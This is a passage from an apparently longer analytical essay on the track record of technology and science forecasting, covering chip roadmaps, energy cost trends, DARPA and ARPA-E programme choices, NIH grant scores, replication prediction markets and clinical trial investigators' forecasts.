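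The roadmaps were weak at judging which obstacles would stop progress. The 1999 edition warned that the red brick wall could block further shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition warned that the industry might reach it as early as 2003. Chips kept shrinking past both dates. Semiconductor Digest's coverage of the 1999 edition had noted that earlier editions also contained red boxes. Heat, which the 2001 tables treated as manageable, did end a major trend.

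Forecasts of when the industry would need something were much more accurate than forecasts of when a particular invention would be ready. The half pitch could stay on schedule because engineers had several ways to reach it, any of which would do. With EUV, they had to solve that technology's own problems one by one. Researchers should likewise expect "somebody will solve this by 2035" to be a more accurate forecast than "this agenda will solve it by 2035".

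### How far the roadmap fulfilled itself

Chip companies used the roadmap to coordinate, so its accuracy reflects more than foresight. A chipmaker can't print finer lines until other companies sell the tools, masks and chemicals, and those companies won't develop them without customers. Neisser and Wurm write that one of the roadmap's main functions is to give suppliers enough notice to develop what the industry will need. In 2001 the lithography group wrote that the industry could not afford to develop every candidate method fully and would have to narrow the list together.

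JEITA's *半導体技術ロードマップ専門委員会 平成16年度報告* (2004), the report of the Japanese roadmap committee, describes the lithography options as the most important item for equipment vendors and says that the criteria for choosing them had been unclear. A method left off the list of options could lose funding and then fail partly for that reason.

Gargini, who chaired the roadmap, credits it with removing several "red brick walls" (requirements with no known manufacturing solution) and with starting the research that led to new transistors. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry's own glossary, quoted in Allan (2010), says some people see it as a "self-fulfilling" prophecy.

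Coordination seems to have been only part of the cause. Chips had been shrinking steadily for decades before the first roadmap, and the same coordination failed to produce faster clocks or larger wafers, or to deliver EUV lithography on time. Agreement on a target can speed up feasible work that requires many companies to act together, but it doesn't solve technical problems such as how to build a brighter light source.

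Red cells in the roadmap marked problems with no known solution, and these warnings attracted research. If the research succeeded, the warning looked like a false alarm. Some of the experts' apparent pessimism about the red brick wall may therefore have been useful. Separating useful warnings from mistaken ones would require comparing red cells that received extra funding with similar ones that did not, and nobody seems to have done so.

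### Experts against trend lines in energy

The chip roadmap combined expert judgement with extrapolation, so we can't tell from its record which was responsible for its successes. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared the two directly for six energy technologies. Experts had earlier given ranges for the future costs of these technologies. The researchers produced model forecasts starting from various past years, then checked both sets of forecasts against actual costs in 2019.

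The models were simple. In one, based on Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In the other, Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The experts were too sure of themselves, since their ranges contained the true cost much less often than the models' did. Their middle estimates were also further from the true cost than the models' were.

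However, both approaches underestimated progress for almost all of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect that supportive policies and market changes across the energy sector broke with past patterns. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an institute involved in the work, quotes a warning that the study covers one period and that its technologies are correlated. If the same policies made several technologies cheaper, the six results provide less evidence than six independent tests would.

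Experts underestimated how quickly wind power would become cheaper. Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory led a 2015 survey in which 163 experts expected costs to fall by 24–30% by 2030 and by 35–41% by 2050. Costs fell much faster over the next five years. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* summarises a second survey, published in 2021, in which experts expected a further fall of 37–49% by 2050. That would leave costs at half the level predicted in 2015. These figures imply that by 2019 wind power was already about as cheap as the first group had expected it to be in 2050.

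Social pressure may explain some of this caution. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. But many expert forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture proved far too optimistic.

Experts may do better when asked to rate a technology's characteristics instead of forecasting its cost directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much customising it needs, and researchers use data on past technologies to convert the ratings into a cost forecast. In a test on wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. The test was retrospective and used technologies already known to have succeeded,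 so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

To use a trend line sensibly, a forecaster needs to know how wrong it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for a model called a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

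Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock permanently shifts the path. If a factory fire raises the price of solar panels by 5% this year, the model's forecast for every later year also rises by 5%.

The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error, measured in units of K², is

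(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks, which add up year by year. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, a mistake that grows in proportion to the horizon and so with its square once the error is squared. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K as well. Suppose a cost has been falling by about 10% a year with yearly shocks of about 10%, and the forecaster has 20 years of changes to work from:

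| Years ahead | Expected fall in cost | Typical error | Share of squared error from misjudging the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | factor of 1.1 | 5% |
| 5 | 39% | factor of 1.3 | 20% |
| 10 | 63% | factor of 1.5 | 33% |
| 20 | 86% | factor of 2.0 | 50% |

Forecast error grows with the time horizon, but the expected fall in cost grows faster. A forecaster can hardly tell whether the cost will fall next year, but can be fairly confident that it will be much lower in twenty years. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

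They tested the formula by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from many past dates, using only the data available at each date. Once they allowed for correlation between one year's shock and the next, the errors grew with the forecast horizon about as expected. But they had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose full records showed no significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting in the past could not have known which ones to drop, so the test probably overstates the method's accuracy when it is unclear whether a technology will improve.

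Trends can also break, as the one in clock speed did. Farmer and Lafond found such breaks too small and too rare to ruin their forecasts overall, but a break could still matter a great deal to someone who depends on a single technology. Gambhir (2021), in a review of cost forecasting, lists material shortages and physical limits on efficiency among the things that could end a trend. Forecasters also can't extrapolate costs for a problem that nobody has solved, because it has no cost history.

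### Dates that depend on money

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, a plan for generating electricity by fusing light atomic nuclei. The planners considered five levels of funding. They expected a demonstration plant in 1990 at the highest level, and in 1993, 1998 and 2005 at the next three. They gave no date for the lowest level, because practical fusion might never arrive with so little funding.

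Later budgets fell below even the lowest level, and no demonstration plant opened by 2005. The planners had predicted a plant by 1990 if the government paid for it, and it did not. Such a forecast should be scored like a bet that is called off when its condition fails, so the four dates count neither for nor against the planners. The forecast for the lowest level has held up so far, but anyone who doubted fusion altogether would have predicted the same.

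Someone deciding whether to rely on a roadmap needs the unconditional probability. Suppose a planner gives a 60% chance of a plant by 1998 with full funding and a 1% chance without it, and the chance of full funding is 10%. The overall chance is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 7%. A reader who remembers only the 60% will greatly overestimate the chance of a plant, even if the planner was perfectly calibrated.

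Planners who make conditional forecasts can also blame any missed date on a lack of money. They can limit this excuse by stating the required budget in advance and attaching probabilities to early steps that already have funding. The backers of EUV don't have this excuse for their later dates. Neisser and Wurm wrote in 2012 that EUV had received more investment than any of its rivals and that the industry was spending what the remaining problems required, so the missed 2014 date counts as an ordinary forecasting error.

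## What does the record of DARPA and similar agencies show about picking hard problems?

The fusion planners of 1976 set dates that depended on government funding they could not secure. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has funded research for the US military since 1958, has had steadier funding and unusual freedom in how to spend it. Its staff choose problems that look barely possible to solve, write down targets and pay other people to try to meet them. For several large AI programmes, anyone can compare the targets with the results.

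### How an agency of this kind picks a problem

DARPA hires scientists and engineers as programme managers for three to five years. It had nearly 100 of them and a budget of about $3 billion a year, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). A manager proposes a problem, wins approval for a programme, invites proposals and recommends which to fund. Outside reviewers have no say, because the agency worries that they mark down the most original ideas. Managers often pay several teams to try competing methods, and they set "go/no-go" milestones, at which a team must show a result or risk losing its funding. DARPA's reliance on these milestones has varied by decade and programme.

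A manager who will leave in a few years has little reason to build a safe record inside the agency. But most managers leave before anyone knows whether the projects they chose succeeded, so they get little chance to learn from their forecasting errors.

George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, drew up a list of questions that a proposed programme had to answer. In paraphrase, they are:

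- What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
- How do people do it now, and where does that fall short?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will work?
- Who cares, and what difference will success make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost?
- How long will it take?
- Which tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it worked?

These questions cover most of what a forecast needs: a date, a method, a reason why the solution matters and a way to tell whether the work succeeded. They don't require a probability, so nobody can use the answers to check a manager's calibration.

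Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that this way of working suits technologies at the start of an S-curve, where progress is still slow but may soon accelerate before levelling off. If so, a manager has to judge timing as well as importance, because money spent too early yields only slow progress.

### Speech understanding, 1971–1976

In 1971 a study group led by the computer scientist Allen Newell set goals for a five-year programme on speech. By 1976 a computer should understand connected sentences from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words and making errors of meaning in fewer than 10% of sentences. The group allowed an artificial grammar and a narrow subject. The resulting programme, Speech Understanding Research, cost about $15 million.

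One system, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, met the target. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and understood about 95% of the test sentences from five speakers. In a 1977 review of the programme, the speech scientist Dennis Klatt put the figure at 44% for a system from the company BBN and 24% for one from the System Development Corporation. The comparison overstates Harpy's advantage, because its grammar allowed far fewer words at each point in a sentence than its rivals' grammars did. Harpy needed more than a minute of computing for each second of speech on the machines of the day, but it met the speed target because the study group had assumed a much faster computer.

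DARPA nevertheless turned down a follow-on programme. Heilmeier was by then the director and wanted research with a clear military application, and a slow system that accepted only sentences from an artificial grammar was of little use to an officer.

The study group was right that the problem, as they had defined it, could be solved, and about when. They were mostly wrong about the method. They had expected systems to succeed by combining separate sources of knowledge about sounds, grammar, meaning and the task. Harpy's builders instead compiled all the permitted sentences into one large network and searched it for the path that best fitted the sound. Later speech recognisers also searched networks, with probabilities estimated from recordings. DARPA judged in 1976 that the solution would not matter, although speech recognition became useful decades later. The precise target made the forecast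 easy to score, but it let a team succeed without building what DARPA wanted.

### Strategic Computing, 1983–1993

DARPA's next large attempt was far broader. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman tell its history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). The agency spent about $1 billion over ten years on chips, computer designs and AI software together, hoping that advances in each would support the others. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted mainly to build up the underlying technology. Robert Cooper, the director, insisted on military applications that Congress would understand, and the 1983 plan named three:

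| Application | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Yearly demonstrations, from following a road to crossing open country alone | Drove about a kilometre of road at roughly walking pace in 1985; later went faster, avoided obstacles and made short cross-country runs |
| Pilot's associate | Software that a fighter pilot could talk to, which would watch the aircraft and its surroundings and suggest plans | Worked in flight simulators, but did not enter service in combat aircraft |
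| Battle management | Software to help naval commanders assess a situation and plan | Staff at Pacific Fleet headquarters used a prototype that tracked ships' readiness and suggested replacements |

The planners expected much of this to come from expert systems, programs that apply if–then rules collected from specialists. They estimated that the vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 a second. Typical systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The planners had therefore specified the method in their forecast, and they treated the remaining difficulty as largely one of size and speed. In practice, the vehicle had trouble with vision. Its software for finding the edges of the road made errors because of shadows and changes in sunlight, which more rules would not have fixed.

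The planners were right that the vehicle problem could be solved and that a solution would matter, but wrong about when and how it would be solved. The pilot's associate worked only in part, and later than planned. The planners came closest to being right on all four judgements with battle management, although the fleet used only a planning aid for a narrow task, which was much less than they had planned. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme produced real technical advances but never achieved machine intelligence.

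One of its most valued results, a scheduling tool called DART, was not among the three applications. Military planners used DART to organise transport during the Gulf War of 1990–91, and DARPA officials later said that the savings had repaid decades of spending on AI. Even if the officials exaggerated, the people who chose the applications had misjudged where the benefit would come from.

DARPA's view of the field also changed when Jacob Schwartz took over its computing office in 1987. He thought the agency should wait for a promising technology, as a surfer waits for a wave, instead of working towards a distant goal whatever the conditions. He did not think AI was the next wave, and he cut its budget heavily. The agency ended the vehicle demonstrations soon afterwards. Schwartz's judgement was a good forecast for expert systems over the next few years. But Carnegie Mellon researchers who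 had worked on the vehicle went on building self-driving vans, including one steered by a small neural network by 1989, and their university later entered the strongest vehicle in DARPA's first desert race.

### Two races in the desert

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should operate without a crew by 2015. DARPA responded with the Grand Challenge, a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself across the Mojave Desert within ten hours. In March 2004 fifteen teams qualified to compete for $1 million on a 142-mile course. None finished, and Carnegie Mellon's vehicle got furthest, at 7.4 miles.

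DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005, on a 132-mile course. This time five of the 23 vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 went further than the best vehicle of 2004.

The best vehicle in 2004 covered only 5% of the course, which would have badly misled anyone judging progress by distance. If a vehicle is equally likely to fail on every mile, it must average about 190 miles between race-ending failures to have an even chance of finishing 132 miles. The best vehicle of 2004 went 7.4 miles before its first. A single failure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that reliability had to improve about 25-fold in 19 months. Many separate faults can each stop a vehicle early, so a team that fixes most of them may see little gain in distance until it fixes the last few.

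DARPA was right that vehicles could drive themselves across a desert, but if it expected a winner in 2004, it was wrong by 19 months. It didn't forecast which method would work, because teams could win the prize with any method. Stanley's software used laser measurements of nearby ground to learn what safe terrain looked like, then searched the camera image for similar terrain farther ahead. The vehicle builders of 1985 also had a laser scanner, but their computers were far slower.

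The problem also turned out to matter, though mainly outside the army. The military missed the 2015 goal by a wide margin. Google hired several of the leading competitors to work on its self-driving car project, which became Waymo and now runs driverless taxis.

### Managers against reviewers at ARPA-E

Three cases are too few to show whether DARPA's managers choose well, and DARPA has no outside reviews to compare their choices with. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which the US government created on DARPA's model and first funded in 2009, provides a better test. It asks outside experts to score every full proposal but lets its managers, called programme directors, ignore the scores.

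Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, analysed 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. Of the 165 finished projects, 55% would have been rejected if the agency had ranked proposals by average reviewer score, not far below the roughly 69% expected if managers had ignored the scores entirely.

When two proposals had the same average score, managers tended to choose the one reviewers disagreed about more, especially if at least one reviewer rated it highly. A low rating from another reviewer did not deter them. They also favoured proposals that reviewers described as "creative", even after the researchers controlled for the average score.

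The projects that managers had rescued from low average scores were about as likely as the others to produce a publication, a patent application or a sign of commercial interest, such as private funding or a new company, but the uncertainty is large. About 32% of all projects attracted commercial interest. The estimated rate for rescued projects was 3 percentage points higher than for the others, with a 95% range from roughly 14 points lower to 20 points higher. Projects with a very low score from one reviewer seemed less likely to lead to a patent application, but with fifteen comparisons, one or two such results could be chance.

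These results fit two explanations. Reviewers' scores may be weak predictors of which projects will succeed, in which case overriding them does no harm. Or the scores may be informative, and managers rescued only those low-scoring proposals in which they saw something the reviewers had missed. Goldstein and Kearney could not tell which was true because they could not observe how the rejected proposals would have turned out, especially the high-scoring ones that managers passed over. They also had at most six years of results, a short time for an agency meant to change how the country produces and uses energy.

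Each quarter, ARPA-E's managers rate every project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a major milestone and may not recover. The National Academies found that the agency had ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%, although 39% of projects had been red at some point. At least 45% had a milestone added or deleted. The average project received an extra $0.2 million and ran half a year longer than planned.

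About a third of projects rated red improved to yellow or green by the next quarter, so stopping every project at its first red rating would have ended many that were about to recover. Some of these recoveries may overstate a team's progress, since a manager can drop a milestone that the team can't reach and then rate it against the remaining ones.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold 'em* that managers changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong. Projects whose time or money they cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This suggests managers could recognise weak projects once work was under way, although disruption from the cuts may explain part of the difference.

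### Expert scores and a forecasting market

*Can experts really assess future technology success?* (Galbraith, DeNoble and colleagues, 2007) followed 69 security and defence technologies for three years after expert reviewers had scored them for a government grant. The scores were poor predictors of which technologies succeeded, and a few simple facts about each project predicted success better. *Predicting Technology Success* (Galbraith, Ehrlich and DeNoble, 2006), a related analysis of 69 technologies, listed firm size and stage of development among the useful predictors.

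This is evidence for starting from base rates, but the test favoured the simple facts. A nearly finished technology has an advantage when researchers measure success after three years, and an expert who gives an early idea a high score may be thinking of a longer period. With only 69 cases, a statistical model can also fit patterns that won't recur in the next batch.

Unlike the grant reviewers and ARPA-E's managers, forecasters in SciCast stated probabilities. SciCast was a prediction market funded from 2013 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. In *SciCast*, Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) describe how it worked. Each question had a current probability, which any user could change. A user who moved it from p to x gained b × log(x/p) points if the event happened, where b is a constant that sets the stakes.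 Users maximized their expected score by entering the probability they believed. For example, with b at 100 and natural logarithms, raising a probability from 20% to 40% gained 69 points if the event happened and lost 29 if it did not. Someone who believed 40% would expect to gain about 10 points, and would expect less from moving the probability to any other value.

Users could also make conditional forecasts, such as the chance of one advance if another came first. This suits research, where one result often depends on another.

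More than 10,000 people joined SciCast, a forecasting market that lasted two years, and they made forecasts on over 700 questions. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* reports that an independent evaluation found SciCast up to 40% more accurate than existing benchmarks. That figure comes from the best comparison, so the typical advantage was probably smaller. Users forecast the price of Google Glass, whether a Microsoft product would include gesture control, and whether a DARPA communications programme would enter its third phase by June 2015. These outcomes depended largely on companies' plans and agencies' decisions. A question about when somebody would demonstrate a working graphene nano-antenna was closer to a forecast of tractability, but few questions of that kind could be settled within two years. SciCast's results are good evidence for pooling forecasts of near-term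 events in technology, but much weaker evidence that a crowd can identify which hard problem will become tractable in ten years.

### Foresight or steering

DARPA's successes show little about how well its managers choose problems. Admirers often cite the internet and satellite navigation, both of which grew partly out of the agency's early research. But an agency that funded 1,000 projects at random, each with a 2% chance of changing the world, could expect 20 to do so. Even Jennifer Gerbi, who ran ARPA-E from 2021 to 2023, writes in *Building a Culture of Risk Taking* (Gerbi, 2023) that explorers return with a new path only "every once in a while".

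Judging the managers would require data on their failures too, and neither agency publishes a full list of them. Each spring ARPA-E publishes a list of projects that have attracted private money, formed companies or found government partners. Goldstein and Kearney had to collect data on the rest at the agency's offices and remove identifying details before taking it away. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told the National Academies that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" in work of this kind. That may be true of the final impact, which can take decades to appear, but an agency could still record a probability for each milestone and check it a year later.

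The best evidence of foresight is in the choice of problem. In 2010 an ARPA-E programme called BEEST set a target of $250 per kilowatt-hour for electric-car batteries, which then cost $800 to $1,200. Its manager chose nine of 74 proposals, covering new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. Before the end of the decade, typical battery packs cost less than the target and electric cars had become a large industry, so the manager had picked a problem that mattered and could be solved soon. But most of the fall in price came from making conventional lithium-ion batteries better and in far larger numbers, which many companies would have done without the programme.

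People sometimes recognise an important technology early. The National Academies mention the silicon solar cell, which *The New York Times* said in 1954 might begin a new era, and the blue light emitters that researchers in the early 1990s knew would transform lighting. These examples have the same weakness as the internet example, because nobody has counted the inventions that newspapers hailed and people later forgot.

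The rival explanation is that the agencies do well by trying several methods and adjusting as results come in. The evidence for this is somewhat better. The speech programme met its target because DARPA had paid for several systems, of which only one succeeded, and the desert races worked without anyone at the agency choosing a method. ARPA-E's managers demonstrably reacted to poor results, but nobody has shown that they could pick winners from proposals. The agency let 94% of projects run to the end, so stopping projects seems to have played a small part. Managers changed targets, budgets and deadlines far more often.

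Steering still takes foresight, because a manager who stops a project is forecasting that further work won't be worthwhile. This forecast is easier than the original one because it covers a shorter period and can draw on the team's own results, but it can be wrong. DARPA abandoned speech recognition in 1976 and returned to it within a decade under Strategic Computing, which funded much of the work on Sphinx, a Carnegie Mellon system that by 1988 recognised about 1,000 words from speakers it had not been trained on. Later work revealed what was lost by stopping in that case, but such losses stay hidden when nobody returns to an abandoned project.

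## Can scientists predict which grants, trials and replications will succeed?

ARPA-E is unusual in letting its managers ignore outside reviewers. Most public funders of science follow reviewers' scores closely, which amounts to predicting that the proposals with the best scores will produce the best research. Several teams have compared such predictions with results, and have done the same for scientists' predictions about clinical trials, experiments and replications. The results are usually known within a few years, and some of the studies are large enough to distinguish skill from luck.

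### Grant scores

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, sends each grant application to one of about 200 committees of scientists. The committees' scores determine each application's percentile, where lower is better, and the NIH generally funds applications from the lowest percentile up until the money runs out.

Two economists followed 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same committee had judged in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. Grants that reviewers had scored about 10 points worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. This suggests that the reviewers noticed something in the proposals that a CV would not reveal.

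Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. They then calculated a statistic called the AUC, which here is the chance that a random grant from the more cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less cited half. The NIH scores had an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

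Both results can be true because a predictor looks weaker when the sample covers only a narrow band of its values, an effect called range restriction. In the full data, each extra point went with about 2% fewer citations. Grants 40 points apart would therefore differ by more than half on average, but grants 5 points apart would differ by only 10%. Citations also vary widely for other reasons. The average grant received 291, with a standard deviation of 574, so a 10% difference is too small to see against that variation.

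The two teams also measured different things. The economists estimated how average output changes with the score, while Fang and colleagues tested how well the score predicts the output of a single grant. They found that the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. A rough calculation from the economists' figures suggests that it accounts for little more than that across the full range of scores. A funder with thousands of grants can still gain from following the scores, because small average differences add up, but they are almost no help to someone choosing between two good proposals.

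Neither team could study the proposals the NIH rejected, which were 86% of the total in 2013. Reviewers may be much better at spotting hopeless proposals than at ranking good ones. Fang and colleagues write that scientists generally agree they can spot serious flaws, but data on funded grants can't confirm this. They suggest that reviewers pick the best fifth of applications and that the NIH then choose among those by lottery or by its own priorities.

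### Published findings

Scientists do better at predicting whether a published finding will replicate. In a replication, researchers repeat a study with new participants. They usually count it as successful if they find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Before the results of four large replication projects came out, scientists gave a probability for each finding in a survey and then traded on the outcomes in a prediction market for real money. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled the forecasts for 103 findings. The last column shows the score for always predicting whichever outcome turned out to be more common:

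| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets correct | Surveys correct | More common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2008 papers | 40 | 37.5% | 70% | 58% | 62.5% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

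The forecasters had skill overall, though in economics they did no better than someone who assumed every finding would replicate. They were also too optimistic. The average market price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but 49% did.

DARPA later funded a larger test, the SCORE programme. Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate claims from 164 papers in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. About half of the papers replicated, and the effects were less than half as large as in the originals (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026).

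Two SCORE teams collected human forecasts of replicability for 3,000 papers, one using surveys and prediction markets and the other using small-group discussions of each claim. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports typical accuracies of 73% for the first team and 68% for the second, with an AUC of 0.76 for both. The press release's higher figures, 76% and 78%, come from the best of several ways of combining the forecasts. The researchers could check the forecasts against only 37 replications, so the first team's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 85%.

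Replication forecasts have an advantage over most forecasts about research, because a published finding comes with evidence. One summary of that evidence is the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Gordon and colleagues found that p-values were related to whether findings replicated. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, a rule based only on the original p-value classified 76% of outcomes correctly, compared with 69% for the final prices in a prediction market. Much of the forecasters' skill may therefore lie in judging the strength of existing evidence, which would be little help in forecasting whether an untried research agenda will succeed.

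Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman's *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017) collected forecasts from 138 experts on whether attempts to repeat mouse experiments would find significant effects. The experts gave an average probability of 75%, but none of the five replications with results succeeded. Their Brier score was 0.55, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Experts working on a study's topic seemed to do worse than the others (0.61 against 0.52), although the difference could be chance. Researchers with more citations did better. But because all five replications failed, the most pessimistic forecasts scored best, so the results can't show whether anyone could tell good findings from bad. Critics also disputed whether the replications had followed the original methods faithfully.

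### Averaging, expertise and new experiments

Forecasting a new experiment is harder, because there is no earlier result to judge. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017), nearly 10,000 people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes under 18 incentives, such as a cash bonus or a comparison with others' scores. The researchers showed 208 economists and psychologists the results for three incentives and asked them to predict the other 15.

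The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. The reason is simple. Suppose each forecast contains an error b that everyone shares, plus a personal error with variance s² that is independent of other people's. The average of n forecasts then has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n

Averaging five forecasts removes four fifths of the error specific to each forecaster, and DellaVigna and Pope found that the average of five experts' forecasts was much more accurate than a single expert's. But averaging doesn't reduce b², the error from the bias that forecasters share. This is why the replication markets ranked findings well but still expected too many of them to replicate.

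Expertise helped less than the experts had expected. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and neither citations nor having worked on the topic improved accuracy. Experts predicted how much effort people would make better than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the incentives by effort. The online workers' average ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.83 for the experts. Online workers may have had an advantage because the experiment was about people like them, an advantage they would not have in ranking research agendas. Forecasters who were more accurate on one incentive were also more accurate on the others, which suggests choosing advisers by their forecasting record instead of their rank.

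A much broader data set gives similar results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments, but their average forecast was still quite informative. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the project's particular field made no difference. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate.

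*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reached the conclusion in its title after examining five studies in which scientists had predicted experimental results.

### Forecasts by machines

BrainBench, a test that researchers at University College London and elsewhere published in 2024, compared neuroscientists with language models. Each question presented two versions of the abstract of a recent paper, one genuine and one with altered results. The models, which are now long out of date, picked the genuine version about 81% of the time, and the 171 neuroscientists did so about 63% of the time. The task is easier than predicting from a proposal what an experiment will find, because the abstracts described the background and methods and offered just two possible results.

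SCORE's automated systems for forecasting replication were less successful. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could not tell claims that would replicate from those that would not. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that helped run SCORE, then held a public competition. According to its *Predicting replicability challenge round 3 results*, none of the ten teams in the first round beat a Brier score of 0.25, but the best model from each of 15 teams did in the second. Of the claims these models rated in the top fifth, 78% replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth.

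The third round used 41 claims from a different replication project, and only 8 of the 15 teams beat 0.25. The models still separated strong claims from weak ones almost as well as before, with replication rates of 61% and 29%. But they were overconfident about the claims they rated highest, possibly because the teams had learned from earlier rounds in which more claims replicated. These results may overstate the models' accuracy, because the organisers chose each team's best model after seeing the outcomes.

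### Investigators and their own trials

Clinical trials allow a direct test of how well researchers forecast their own projects. Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University emailed the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials and asked for the probability that each trial would show a significant benefit, recruit as many patients as planned and finish on time. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, compared the 740 replies with what happened. The base-rate score belongs to a rule that always gives the success rate of similar past trials:

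| Event | Average forecast | Happened | Brier score | Base-rate score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Finished on time | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The investigators could predict fairly well which trials would show a benefit, but they could hardly predict which would finish on time. Their optimism offset what they knew about benefits, so they scored the same as someone who always answered 50%.

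Only 17% of the investigators replied, and only 104 trials had a main result to check. The recruitment standard was strict, since a trial that enrolled 99% of its target counted as a failure. But that standard can't explain why investigators gave themselves a 72% chance of meeting deadlines that they met 13% of the time.

Some of the optimism would appear even if investigators had no bias. Suppose an investigator considers ten equally promising treatments, slightly overrating some and underrating others. The one that looks best goes into the trial, and it will usually be one the investigator overrated. Researchers choose their agendas in the same way, so they should expect to have overrated the one they are working on. The missed deadlines fit better with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take.

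### Other people's trials

Oncologists seemed much worse at forecasting. Kimmelman's group asked 137 of them, from three cancer specialties, about five trials in their own specialty. Their average Brier score was 0.29, and their AUC of 0.52 was about what guessing would give. They weren't optimistic, though, since they gave an average probability of 34% and 40% of the trials succeeded. The study covered at most 15 trials, so it is only weak evidence that oncologists lack forecasting skill.

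A later experiment with 25 trials gave a better result. Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, collected 1,217 forecasts from 148 cancer specialists. Half of the specialists first practised on five finished trials and learned how accurate they had been. The training made no clear difference, with Brier scores of 0.21 with it and 0.22 without it, but both groups beat 0.25. The specialists' AUCs of 0.73 and 0.70 were close to the investigators' 0.76 for their own trials, and the specialists were much better calibrated. The comparison is loose because the trials were different, but it suggests that project leaders may be little better than well-informed outsiders at judging whether their projects will succeed, and clearly worse calibrated.

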